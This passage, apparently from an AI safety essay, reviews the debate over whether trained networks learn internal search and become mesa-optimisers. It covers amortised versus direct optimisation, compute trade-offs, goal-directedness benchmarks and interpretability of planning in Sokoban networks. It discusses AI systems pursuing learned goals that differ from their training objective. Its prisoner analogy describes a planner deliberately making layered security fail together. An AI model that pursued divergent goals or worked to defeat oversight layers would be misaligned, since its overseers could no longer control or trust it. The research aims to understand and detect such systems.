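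Vendrov thinks that human problem-solvers evaluate perhaps a few dozen possibilities and rely on abstractions and analogies for the rest, which he calls "not very search-like". He takes the same view of a network that runs five steps of gradient descent internally before acting, because whatever set up the starting point and the error signal would have done nearly all the optimisation. Wentworth's definition, however, sets no minimum number of candidates.

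So the two of them could agree about everything a network does and still disagree about whether it searches. The fixed-budget argument counts strongly against a network that examines thousands of options in one pass, but much less against the kind of search Wentworth expects.

### Whether heuristics are enough

Shah, the commenter who thought that a large enough bundle of heuristics could play chess well, went further than Vendrov and claimed that heuristics were enough for "arbitrary levels of performance". He suspected that if AlphaZero's network was doing something like a tree search internally, a larger network with the same training would no longer do it. Wentworth expects nearly the reverse, that general-purpose search will emerge once a system has learned plenty of heuristics.

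Shah's claim is trivially true in one sense, because a table with the best move for every possible chess position would play perfectly without comparing anything. But nobody could build that table, so the claim is interesting only for systems small enough to build.

The SHA256 game led Shah to limit his claim to "realistic" tasks, but it is a weaker counterexample than it looks because it always starts from an empty string and lasts only ten turns. If the first player can force a win, they can do it with 31 stored moves, one for each position that the opponent's replies can lead to. If the second player can force a win, they need 62. The participant who proposed the game also offered a one-player version that starts from a random string, which rules out such a short list. Shah later wrote that he was no longer sure a network couldn't learn that version, since in the limit it could memorise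 the answers, and it might reach some accuracy even without memorising them.

Even if he was wrong about this and heuristics are hopeless at the random version, it wouldn't follow that training produces a search, because the same thing that makes a task require search can also prevent a network from learning to do it in a single pass. SHA256 works in 64 successive rounds, so following a single line of play for ten turns takes at least 640 rounds in series. A network with 50 serial steps couldn't do that unless it found a shortcut that cryptographers have missed, so it would probably end up guessing.

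Humans look like a better counterexample. One commenter told Vendrov that search seems central to what people can do, and asked what an equally capable algorithm without search would look like. Vendrov admitted that he had only pointed vaguely to hierarchical control as an alternative. He attributed humans' advantage over other species to language and imitation, which let knowledge accumulate across generations. The commenter replied that search could still be important even if culture matters a great deal. Vendrov also said that AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, plays very well but probably doesn't evaluate many possibilities before it acts, though he was not reporting on its internal workings.

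He was less sure about AlphaZero's network with the tree search switched off. He guessed that it doesn't search either. But it is trained to imitate the results of a search, so he thought it might go wrong in similar ways.

### Direct and amortised optimisation

Learning to reproduce the results of optimisation is called *amortisation*. Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022) brought the term into this debate from statistics. A *direct* optimiser finds a response to each new situation by optimising on the spot, as a chess program does when it explores possible moves. An *amortised* optimiser learns a mapping from situations to good responses, then applies it.

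Write s for a situation, a for an action and U for the score. A direct optimiser computes

$$a^*(s) = \arg\max_{a} U(s, a)$$

afresh for every s. An amortised optimiser instead has parameters φ, which training chooses using many examples of a situation sᵢ and a good response aᵢ:

$$\phi^* = \arg\min_{\phi} \sum_i L\big(f_\phi(s_i), a_i\big).$$

Here f is the network, and L measures how far its answer is from the good one. In a new situation s, the network outputs f(s), and computing that output doesn't have to involve U.

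The term "amortisation" comes from spreading a large initial cost over many uses. Suppose that the delivery robot takes ten seconds to plan a route and one second to recall a stored one, and that learning the routes took 900,000 seconds. Recall saves nine seconds per delivery, so after 100,000 deliveries the robot has saved as much time as the learning took. Developers run popular models far more often than that, so they have a reason to want amortisation even without Vendrov's fixed budget.

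An amortised optimiser is limited by its training examples. A direct optimiser, such as a chess program with a tree search, needs only the rules and a lot of computation, whereas an amortised player has to see millions of games. With unlimited computation, the direct optimiser would find the best move. The amortised one would match the moves in its training data as closely as possible, so it would rarely play the best move if the data rarely included it. Millidge therefore expects amortised systems to stay fairly close to their previous behaviour, but thinks direct optimisers could diverge arbitrarily far from theirs.

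In practice, engineers combine the two. AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, uses learned judgements to suggest moves to its planner and to estimate how good a position is without playing it out. Humans seem to be hybrids too. According to the psychological research that Millidge summarises, people act largely out of habit when a task is familiar or they have too much on their minds, and plan when the task is new and they have the energy. A participant in the discussion of the 2019 paper saw a similar pattern in a child who began each new logic puzzle game with trial and error, gradually came to recognise solutions at a glance, and went back to trial and error when the levels got harder. Millidge expects advanced AI to be a hybrid that relies mainly on amortisation, but says he is "highly uncertain".

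In this vocabulary, a mesa-optimiser in the 2019 sense is a direct optimiser that forms inside a network during amortised training. It could form because the best way to predict the solution to some problems is to solve them. Millidge thought powerful ones would have difficulty forming within one pass through a network with a fixed number of layers, because tree search needs repetition and branching. A reader objected that nobody knows what architecture a direct optimiser needs, and that networks of this kind can express a surprisingly wide range of procedures. The limit also applies only to a single pass. A language model reads its own earlier output, so a search could run across many passes, most obviously when the model writes it out as text.

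### Replacing search with training

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much run-time search extra training can replace in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a diamond-shaped board. Jones used the AlphaZero method to train about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, then varied the tree search of networks from different stages of training on the 9×9 board between 1 and 512 positions. To reach a given playing strength, a network trained with ten times as much computation needed only about one-fifteenth as much at run time. This held until the search was down to a single position, at which point the network was choosing moves without looking ahead.

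Strength stayed about the same as long as training computation × (run-time computation)^0.85 did. For a network of fixed size, a hundred times more training would therefore make up for searching one position instead of 225.

Jones had expected that improving play would take much less computation at run time than in training, and was surprised that training could so easily replace run-time computation. His explanation is that a search at run time only has to optimise for one position, while training has to optimise for all the positions that might come up. The 2019 toy model with N towns relies on the same reasoning. But positions in Hex vary enormously, and training still replaced search at a steady rate. Presumably what a network learns from one position helps it in many others, whereas the toy model assumes that it doesn't.

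The result supports Shah up to a point. It shows that a learned policy can match a searching player in this game, but not that the policy is a bundle of heuristics, because Jones didn't examine what happens inside the networks. The networks also learned from games in which a 64-position search helped choose every move, so training required search even though the finished player didn't. The training needed for perfect play, with that same 64-position search, rose about sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and one column. If that continued, going from 9×9 to 12×12 would take 343 times as much training. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports similar gains from training computation in Connect Four and Pentago, but it cites only Jones for the trade-off between training and run-time search.

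For language models, the trade-off between computation in training and at run time seems to depend on the task and on how developers use the extra computation. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) adopts an earlier hypothesis that doubling training computation makes up for halving computation at run time. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyses a simplified model in which a system draws several answers and a reward model, trained to score answers, picks one. Drawing more answers beats more training if the reward model is good and the task is easy enough, but this advantage shrinks as the task gets harder. In the linear model of *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026), training also makes each further attempt at run time more effective. While that effect is still growing, it is worth putting more computation into training than a fixed trade-off would suggest.

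Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, looked for the best way to use separate budgets for training and for running a model. They fitted their formulas to 106 small language models with between 5 million and 901 million parameters. A smaller model can train on more text for the same training budget and make more attempts for the same running budget. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that is right 10% of the time therefore has a 65% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts, which is better than a model ten times its size that is right 50% of the time but can make only one attempt on the same budget. Roberts and colleagues found that the best models were much smaller than those produced by the standard recipe and had trained on far more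 text, and they confirmed this by training some of these smaller models.

Their measure assumes that something can recognise the right answer among the attempts. The whole system then generates candidates and selects one, which is search in Vendrov's sense, but it happens outside the network. Here, more training per parameter went together with more external search. A smaller network does less computation per pass, so by Vendrov's reasoning, a developer who followed this recipe would also leave less room for search inside the network.

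Giving a network more steps within a pass tests the effect of the fixed budget more directly. In *There Is No Free Loop*, Sukthanker and Cameron (2026) took Alibaba's trained Qwen models and ran some of their layers twice, which added 25% to 29% to the computation for each piece of text. They compared each looped model with a twin that had the same further training but no loop. The smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, improved from 44.2% to 48.3% on two mathematics benchmarks. The models with 4 and 9 billion parameters did not improve significantly, and one training recipe made the 4-billion model clearly worse. The harder benchmarks had room to show a gain, since the 9-billion model beat the 4-billion one by up to 13 points on them.

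Some of the small model's gain came from finishing answers that would otherwise have run on until they hit the length limit. A rule that forces the model to stop reasoning and answer raised the unlooped version to 54%. When both versions used that rule and equal computation, the looped model still led by 57.3% to 54.8%. Sukthanker and Cameron also note that models do benefit from loops they learn during pretraining on hundreds of billions of tokens or more. Extra steps therefore seem to help mainly networks that have been trained extensively to use them, so relaxing the limit on computation is not enough to make search appear. Even where loops help, the network might be refining a single estimate rather than comparing options.

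### No search, or only a little

The fixed-budget argument shows that considering more candidates leaves a network less computation for each, but not that considering only one is best. Suppose a network divides its computation equally among several candidate answers and can recognise the best of them. If the quality of the candidates follows a bell curve, choosing the better of two raises the expected quality of the answer by 0.56 standard deviations, and each further candidate adds less. But suppose also that each halving of the computation per candidate lowers the quality of all of them by a fixed amount.

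| Candidates | Gain from choosing the best | Net gain if halving costs 0.2 | Net gain if halving costs 0.4 | Net gain if halving costs 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.16 | −0.04 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.63 | 0.23 | −0.17 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.82 | 0.22 | −0.38 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.97 | 0.17 | −0.63 |

Search disappears only if halving the computation behind an answer makes it worse by more than 0.56. If the loss is 0.4, the network does best by comparing about four candidates, which is a very shallow search. The model favours search by assuming that the network can recognise the best candidate perfectly and without any computation, though it also understates the benefits of search by not letting candidates share work. Nobody knows the real figures. But if doubling the computation behind a direct answer helps less as networks grow, halving it also does less harm, so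 larger networks should have more use for comparing options.

Shah remarked that adding a small hand-written tree search can always improve a bundle of heuristics, and that he'd expect the best agent at any level of computation to have that form. So even the strongest advocate of heuristics in this debate thinks the best agent would use some search. His remark leaves open whether gradient descent could reach such a search inside the network. Vendrov's case is convincing against deep searches that enumerate options within a single pass, but weak against a few comparisons here and there.

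Vendrov suspects that, at a given level of capability, search fails more catastrophically in new situations than control does. He suggests that an agent trained end to end might be safer than a system that writes programs for people, because those programs would tend to use explicit search with simple, brittle objectives, as human programmers do. But he isn't sure how much of the danger comes from search, and a network that searches only a little doesn't necessarily avoid that danger. A delivery robot might compare three plans each morning and leave everything else to rules. The comparison would use a tiny fraction of its computation but decide where it went all day. If it ranked the plans by how many yellow grit bins they passed, the rules would competently carry out the plan that passed the most bins.

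## The case that being an optimiser is a matter of degree

A robot that compares three plans each morning and follows rules for the rest of the day is hard to classify. It searches far less than the term "mesa-optimiser" suggests, but it is more than a rule-follower, because the morning comparison decides where it goes. Researchers who hold the third view expect many capable networks to be mixtures of this kind, so they prefer to ask how much a network optimises, and in what ways, rather than whether it does.

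### A table that acts like a planner

In 2020 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, wrote a report on the risks of advanced AI that included an account of what it takes for a system to have goals. In the discussion of the report, Adam Gleave raised the case of a lookup table that behaves exactly like a searching agent. For the delivery robot, the table would list the turn that the map-using robot would take at each junction for each address. Under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, the map-using robot is an optimiser and the robot with the table isn't, because it only looks up answers, even though the two robots would drive identically.

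In a town with 5,000 junctions and 1,000 addresses, the table has five million entries, which would fit easily on a phone. If any of ten streets might be closed, there are 1,024 combinations of open and closed streets, and the table needs about five billion entries. With a hundred such streets it would need more than 10³⁶, which nobody could store. So a table can imitate a planner only where few things vary. If a system of limited size copes well with a vast number of combinations, it must be working out some of its answers, though perhaps by a general rule rather than by search.

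Ben Garfinkel, who also took part in the discussion, doubted that any principled line separates optimisers from other systems. Gleave's table illustrates why. Suppose an engineer stores the best routes between 50 large junctions and leaves the robot to search for a way to the nearest of them. The engineer then stores routes between 500 junctions, and later between all 5,000. The search gets shorter each time until none is left, and the robot doesn't obviously stop being an optimiser at any point. Any cut-off between the two ends of this range would therefore be fairly arbitrary, although the ends do differ, since only a robot that still searches can cope with a closure that nobody anticipated.

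Despite this sort of difficulty, Ngo argued in his report that behaviour alone doesn't show what a system is after. He argued that one can describe practically any behaviour as maximising some utility function, and that a system with limited abilities can pursue a goal without taking the best actions for it, so researchers have to examine how such a system thinks. He called the 2019 definition "a promising start", but found the idea of explicit representation tricky, since it is unclear what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly.

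### What the 2019 definition leaves out

Matthew Barnett had made the same point a year earlier in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* (2019), where he argued that humans clearly don't meet the definition, although they are supposed to be its prototypical example. He said that a person making a decision usually considers three or four alternatives at most, so heuristics have already ruled out most options before any comparison starts. He also saw little reason to think that the brain then scores these alternatives against an explicit objective. He took "explicit" to mean easy to extract, and predicted that extracting a coherent objective from a human brain would be very difficult.

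*Searching for Search* (2022), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, suggests quantifying this by working out where a system's bits of optimisation come from. In the earlier four-move example, a chess player needs 19.6 bits to choose one of 810,000 possible lines of play. If the player seriously considers only four lines, comparing them supplies 2 bits and heuristics supply the other 17.6. By this measure, search accounts for about 10% of the player's optimisation.

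Barnett also complained that the definition misses some harmful failures. He described a small network trained to collect keys and open chests. It moves towards a key when one is in view and otherwise follows the wall. From the outside it looks like an agent that wants keys, but it only selects at the last layer, where it picks the action with the highest output. He preferred to talk about *malign generalisation*, in which a system trained for one thing does something else in use, with results so bad that its developers would rather it had failed completely.

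Commenters resisted both points. One suggested that the attackers of 11 September 2001 had searched among plans for one that met their objective. Barnett accepted that people sometimes deliberate like this, but thought it was a small part of what they do. When asked for a realistic case of malign generalisation without a mesa-optimiser, he admitted he hadn't argued the point adequately. The lunar lander example was his later attempt to do so.

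Another commenter imagined three prisoners. Alice thinks about nothing except escape. Carol would walk through an open door but otherwise reads, works and socialises. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends the other hour gathering information and planning his escape. A psychologist would group Bob with Carol, since they spend 96% of their time in the same way, but a prison architect would group him with Alice. Five layers of security that are each 90% reliable will hold Carol with 99.999% certainty, because only bad luck could make them all fail at once. Bob, like Alice, will look for a way to make them fail together, though he'll take somewhat longer.

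The 99.999% figure assumes that failures are independent, but any planner can undermine that assumption, however little time it spends planning. This counts against measuring optimisation by its share of a system's time or computation. The chess player's 2 bits could likewise decide the game. A useful measure of degree has to include what the search controls as well as how much searching the system does.

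Shah, who had discussed the topic with Barnett before the post appeared, separated three levels of worry. The most general is that a system might generalise in any harmful way. The most specific is that it contains an explicit search algorithm, world model and utility function. Shah worried about the level in between, where it makes sense to describe the system as pursuing a goal and that goal differs from the one used in training. A co-author of the 2019 paper basically agreed, and was happy to drop the claim that agents are well described as optimisers so long as people kept the claim that a system's own goals generally differ from its reward.

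That is a large concession with practical consequences. Barnett pointed out that if networks don't contain explicit objectives, a tool for finding a network's objective may have no clearly defined one to find.

### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Abram Demski argued that people use "optimiser" for two different kinds of process. A *selection* process can try many options and measure how good each one is, and only its final choice matters. His main example is simulated annealing, an algorithm that repeatedly proposes a solution, gets a score for it and tries again. A *control* process gets only one attempt. A heat-seeking missile, for example, follows a single path, and each adjustment affects which adjustments it can make later. Hubinger and colleagues had limited their definition of an optimiser to selection, and Demski thought this choice wasn't obviously right.

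Demski described a range of cases that begins with bottle caps and thermostats. Plants are like very complicated thermostats. They achieve complex goals in complex surroundings, although no part of them seems to represent a target. A guided missile may track its target with a simple world model, but it still steers by fixed formulas. A chess program is also a controller, because every move affects the rest of the game, but it chooses each move by searching. Only the chess program clearly meets the 2019 definition, but Demski thought systems start to look like agents somewhere before that stage.

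The two kinds of process also occur inside each other. A search algorithm with limited computation has to choose which option to evaluate next, and it can't recover the computation it uses on a bad one, so choosing what to evaluate is itself a control problem. This fits the previous section's picture of a small search guided by a lot of learned judgement.

Control is harder to measure than selection. In a selection process, a researcher can count the options and compare the final choice with a random one. A controller takes only one path, so the researcher has to decide what else it might have done, and nothing about the controller determines which alternative is the right comparison. Suppose a missile hits an aircraft that random steering would hit once in 1,024 attempts. Compared with random steering, the missile has supplied 10 bits of optimisation. If flying straight would hit the aircraft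 once in four attempts, the missile has supplied only 2 bits compared with flying straight.

Demski tried several ways of making the distinction between selection and control precise, and found counterexamples to them. One was that selection happens offline, where only the end result matters, and control happens online, where every step matters. Natural selection is a counterexample because each organism really lives or dies, which makes it look more like control by this definition. He ended by suggesting that selection and control might be two ways of analysing a system rather than two types of system, and said he was still "somewhat confused".

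### Six traits of a goal-directed agent

Ngo replaced the single question with several by listing six traits of goal-directed agents, each of which a system can have to varying degrees.

| Trait | What the system does | How a system might lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world | A sophisticated model of language or physics that leaves itself out |
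| Planning | Considers a wide range of possible sequences of actions, including long ones | A question-answerer that only considers which subproblem to solve next |
| Consequentialism | Chooses among plans by the value of their outcomes | A person who keeps to a rule even when breaking it would turn out better |
| Scale | Takes account of effects that are far away in space or time | An agent concerned only with small, nearby events |
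| Coherence | Is internally unified behind the plan it judges best | A person whose impulses conflict with their considered goals |
| Flexibility | Adapts its plans as circumstances change | A member of a group of AIs that can carry out the group's plan but not rethink it |

Ngo thought a calculator probably has none of these traits. A satellite navigation system is consequentialist to a limited extent, because it sends drivers around congestion, and it may have some of the other traits slightly. Most animals are self-aware, consequentialist and coherent to varying degrees. An artificial general intelligence, as traditionally conceived, has all six traits.

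The delivery robots show that a system can have some of these traits without the others. The map-using robot plans well and adapts to closed bridges, but its goal may not extend beyond the current parcel. A robot that optimises for speed on weekdays and for something else in the rain might plan just as well but would be less coherent. A robot that pursued one goal very consistently by following rules would be coherent without planning.

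How likely mesa-optimisers are therefore depends on which traits we require, and how much of each. The arguments about compact programs and fixed budgets mostly concern planning, so we learn little from them about whether a planner will also be coherent or care about distant effects. Ngo thought that high intelligence would not be enough to produce agency, and that training would have to select for it. He could imagine language models answering questions that no human can answer while having none of the six traits. But he also thought that training in complex environments, particularly competitive ones, would reward agents for planning further ahead, and that developers would have commercial reasons to choose such training. Scale is a partial exception to the need for selection, since he expected goals learned in small settings to spread to larger ones.

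### Systems without a separate goal

The 2019 picture of a mesa-optimiser separates its objective from the capabilities that serve it. Shah thought it plausible that training would instead produce systems with broad skills, useful even in fairly unfamiliar domains, that don't divide into "two clean parts". In a new situation, such a system would have no single obvious objective to pursue. People are his main example. Someone might want to raise a family, then realise that a life of public service would be more fulfilling, and it is hard to say which single objective they were optimising throughout. He suspected, though he wasn't sure, that such a system would also be more efficient than one with two clean parts, mostly because humans and animals don't have that division.

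Another participant worried that an AI might change its objective on its own, and asked how anyone could check that such a messy system was following norms or limiting how hard it optimised. Shah replied that he was only forecasting what such systems would look like, and that they might be more dangerous than the optimisers of the 2019 paper, because they change their objectives, or safer.

A probability for mesa-optimisers means little unless the reader knows which definition it is based on, as Shah's estimates show. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he gave a probability of about 70% that artificial general intelligence would be a mesa-optimiser, if it arrived within two decades and through essentially current techniques. Yet in his response to Barnett's post, he called it very unlikely that most powerful AI systems would be optimisers as the 2019 paper defined them.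 He may have changed his mind, but the two statements are also compatible if "mesa-optimiser" had a broader meaning in the interview.

Marius Hobbhahn describes what an undivided system might look like inside. He compares a network to a chess grandmaster who has one second to move. The grandmaster can't examine a tree of possibilities, so they rely on heuristics shaped by years of slower analysis. With a little longer, they might follow a few lines of play and skip most of the steps. Hobbhahn expects networks to use a similar "complicated stack of heuristics", with elements borrowed from several kinds of search. He thinks that tidy search algorithms, which repeat one step many times, are a poor fit for networks without recurrence, and adds that the argument would need rethinking for more recurrent architectures.

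Hobbhahn predicts that a model like GPT-3 that plays chess will not call on an internal optimiser, and that it will use different circuits for chess and Go, even though one search algorithm could handle both games. Wentworth's argument suggests a shared planner, and researchers could test this by looking for the point at which the two computations diverge. Vendrov would also expect separate circuits, but unlike Vendrov, Hobbhahn expects fragments of search among the heuristics. Hobbhahn also expects a network's ability to search internally to grow gradually, whereas Wentworth thinks that capabilities could jump when general-purpose search appears. Gradual growth would give researchers time to study mesa-optimisation before it became powerful, but there would be no clear warning sign that it had begun.

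### Measuring the degree

Even if every system is an optimiser to some degree, the degree can be informative when people can measure it and the measurements predict something else. One way to measure it is to change the goal inside a system and see how much of its behaviour follows. Suppose researchers replace the stored address in a delivery robot and watch 100 trips. A robot that plans every route should go to the new address each time. If only 40 trips change, the robot is only partly a planner, and those 40 trips indicate where its planner controls the route.

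Another test is to give the system more time. A robot that looks up its turns will give the same answer after ten seconds as after one, whereas a robot that compares routes can consider more of them. This is weaker evidence by itself, because a system might also use the time to refine a single estimate. Neither test requires deciding where optimisation begins, and the three main views lead to different expectations about the results.

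Such tests are much harder to carry out on a real network. *Searching for Search* points out that a search may never represent complete solutions. A chess network might search through threats it must deal with instead of through moves, so a researcher who looked for candidate moves would find nothing and might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't search. Researchers often use a *probe*, a small model trained to read information from a network's internal activity. But a probe that seems to detect whether a king is safe might instead be detecting the number of pieces on the board. Changing the internal activity and observing the effect gives better evidence, but it is difficult to change the network's representation of the king's safety without disturbing many related ones.

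Some recent work measures a different kind of degree, which is how fully a model uses its abilities in pursuit of a goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define this as

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{actual}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{full}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}.$$

Here R is the score on a task. Its three versions are the score the model gets, the score random actions would get, and the score the model would get if it fully used its relevant abilities. A result of 1 means full goal-directedness, and 0 means the model does no better than chance.

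In one of their tasks, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, using measurements that are noisy but that it can repeat. To measure the model's ability, they separately asked it to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. Two random blocks have a combined height of 15 cm on average. If the simulated builder averaged 17 cm and the model averaged 16.5 cm, they would have beaten the random average by 2 cm and 1.5 cm, and the model's goal-directedness would be 1.5/2, or 0.75.

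Everitt, Shah and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Most were not fully goal-directed, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only part of a larger task. Prompts that urged them to try harder helped only somewhat. Goal-directedness scores were fairly consistent across tasks and differed from task performance, which suggests that they reflect a real property of the models. But all eight models are now old, and the team couldn't systematically test reasoning models, which kept making up the environment's responses.

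A high score also doesn't show whether a model searches. Gleave's lookup table could score 1 if it did as well on the whole task as its performance on the parts implied. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that behavioural measures also falter when goals are coarse or underspecified, when there is uncertainty, and when several agents interact.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined behavioural tests with probes. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, move one step at a time through grids with walls, and compared its moves with the best possible ones. It made more mistakes in larger and more crowded grids. It did about as well when they swapped the start and the goal, so the model can head for a different destination when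 its instructions change.

When the model needed a key to open a door in the grid, it succeeded every time. When there was no door to open, it still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key, although some would have done so by chance. When two paths were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67% of the time. A single score would not show that the model can pursue a subgoal it needs but also tends to pursue things that only look like subgoals.

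The probes found a rough map inside the network, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. The probes could also decode several planned moves in advance. Before the model reasoned in text, its internal activity contained more information about the layout and the later steps, and afterwards it was more focused on the next move. Decoding a plan doesn't show how the network arrived at it, since the network could have recalled a familiar sequence of moves or compared several. Changing the goal's position on the internal map, without changing the instructions, would at least show whether the plan depends on that position.

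## Evidence from networks trained on games and puzzles

Games and puzzles make it easier to investigate whether a network searched for a plan or recalled it. Their rules are exact, a computer can often work out the best moves, and some of the networks that play them are small enough for researchers to examine piece by piece. Most of the direct evidence for learned search comes from such networks, and nearly all of it dates from 2024 or later.

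### Three tests for learned search

If a network chooses moves by searching, researchers should be able to find its later moves represented inside it before it makes them. They can train a probe to predict those moves from the network's internal activity, but that activity also encodes the board, so the probe might be computing the moves from the board. Researchers therefore check that the probe does much better than one given only the board, or one attached to an untrained network.

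Editing the represented moves should also change what the network does. If researchers erase a planned left turn and the network turns left anyway, the plan they found wasn't guiding it. A network that searches should also play better with more computation, because it has more time to compare moves.

A network could pass all three tests without searching. Suppose a delivery robot recalls a complete list of turns for each address and corrects mistakes in the list while it waits at the depot. A probe could read its later turns, editing the list would change its route, and waiting would improve the route, but the robot would never compare two routes. It is harder to show that a network makes such comparisons.

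### Planning-like behaviour in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a single push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. Someone who pushes each box to the nearest target will often get stuck.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained networks on levels with four boxes. The networks learned from reward alone, without a built-in planner. Engineers had usually given such systems one, either by including a simulator of the game or by designing the network to mirror a planning algorithm. The most successful design, the DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), has three layers, which it runs three times before each move, and a memory that lasts from one move to the next. Each layer holds a stack of grids with the same layout as the board.

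After a billion training steps, the DRC solved 99% of levels that were not used in training. A system that simulates possible futures solved 84%, and two networks with planning built into their structure solved 57% and 56%. But an ordinary image-processing network with no memory solved 96%, so a high score is weak evidence of planning.

Other results were more suggestive. When Guez and colleagues raised the number of boxes from four to seven, the DRC's performance fell by only 3.5%, compared with 34% for the system with the simulator. They also made the DRC stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, so it could compute without changing the board. It then solved about 5% more medium-difficulty levels. A simpler network with memory but without the grid layout did not improve with the pause.

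The DRC also generalised better than a smaller version with one layer that runs once per move. After training on only 10,000 levels, the DRC did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on its training levels, while the smaller network did 33.5 points worse. This is some evidence against the suggestion that tight limits on size push networks towards general methods. However, the DRC also does about three times as much computation, so the result fits the claim that a shortage of computation discourages search.

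Guez and colleagues deliberately defined planning by behaviour. They asked whether a definition should exclude a network that had learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly, and preferred to measure how well an agent generalises, how much data it needs and whether it benefits from extra time. These tests leave open whether a network is a mesa-optimiser, because a large set of heuristics that improves its answer over several steps might also pass them.

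### Reading and changing the plan

Six years later, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside a DRC they had trained themselves. They required a planner to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them.

Bush and colleagues trained a probe to predict, for each square of the board, whether a box would later leave that square, and in which direction. Another probe predicted how the agent would next arrive there. The probes had only 160 parameters each, too few to do much computation themselves, and they far outperformed probes that saw only the board. When drawn as arrows on the squares, the predictions formed connected paths from boxes to targets. When the researchers gave the network five extra steps of computation, these paths matched its later moves more closely with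 every pass through its layers.

The researchers then edited the network's plan. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and altered the network's activity to mark the short route as unused and point towards the long one. An edit counted as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. Edits to the agent's own path succeeded 90% to 99% of the time, depending on the layer, compared with around 30% for random edits of similar size. Edits to a box's path succeeded 56% of the time in the first layer and 81% in the last.

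The evidence that the network evaluates its plans was weaker. Bush and colleagues gave examples in which it seemed to lay out an obvious route, run into a problem and switch to a longer one. This looks like evaluation, but the examples didn't show what caused the switch.

Around the same time, the AI safety organisation FAR.AI was studying its own DRC. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that a probe could predict box movements 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. They edited the network's plans on difficult levels from a standard collection rather than on specially built ones. Changing the planned direction of a box had the intended effect 49% of the time. The rate rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without obviously trapping the box. Once they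 stopped interfering, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it, whereas a robot that merely read from a stored list would have carried on with the altered list.

Taufeeque and colleagues also noticed that the network sometimes walked in circles near the start of a level, even though every step reduced its reward. At the start of these circles, its plan was worse than at comparable moments in other levels, and the plan improved about 60% faster per step than usual. When they made the network wait six steps before moving, about three-quarters of the early circles disappeared. When they retrained it with the option of standing still for a smaller penalty, it replaced much of the walking with standing. Training had apparently rewarded the network for taking extra time to compute.

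Most of the benefit of extra waiting appeared within the first 70 million training steps. After about 200 million, it stopped growing on hard levels and slowly shrank on medium ones. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect this is because the network was learning when to pause without help. Another possible reason is that further training had stored more of the answers, as it did in Jones's experiments with Hex.

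Despite all this, they concluded in 2024, with low confidence, that the DRC does not search. They distinguished having a plan from choosing among several, and could not find any representation of how good each plan was. Also, the levels on which the network needed more thinking time did not correspond to those on which A* had to examine more positions.

### How the Sokoban network finds a path

In a later study from FAR.AI, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion by examining the network's parameters as well as its activity. They checked all 96 grids in the network's main working memory and found that 59 store future moves. In one of these grids, a high value on a square means that a box there will go right; in another, it means that the box will go down.

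Suppose a box has to move two squares down and two to the right to reach its target. The network first marks the squares next to the box with possible pushes, and the squares next to the target with pushes that would move the box onto the target. The marks then spread one square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target, until the two trails meet. A trail spreads more strongly in a straight line than around a corner, so it tends to turn only when something is in the way.

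Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a trail that has hit a dead end and weaken it. A trail in another direction can then grow from an earlier square, which is a form of backtracking. If two trails lead away from the same square, they suppress each other until only the stronger is left. The network stores moves for the more distant future in separate grids, so later pushes don't compete with immediate ones. Finally, it computes how the agent must walk to push the boxes along these trails, and extracts the next step.

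To test this description, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the 59 path grids had carried over from the previous step, and the network solved 58% fewer levels. Doing the same to the other 37 grids reduced the number of levels solved by only 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path grids reduced it by 41%. When they made the negative values at a wall positive in one level, the network tried to run its plan through the wall. Over a larger set of levels, the same change prevented the neighbouring part of the plan from weakening in 85% of cases for distant moves and 49% for near ones.

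Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, developed much the same mechanism. Although the original network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, strengthening the parameters that extend the trails let it solve a 40 × 40 level, which a table of stored answers couldn't do.

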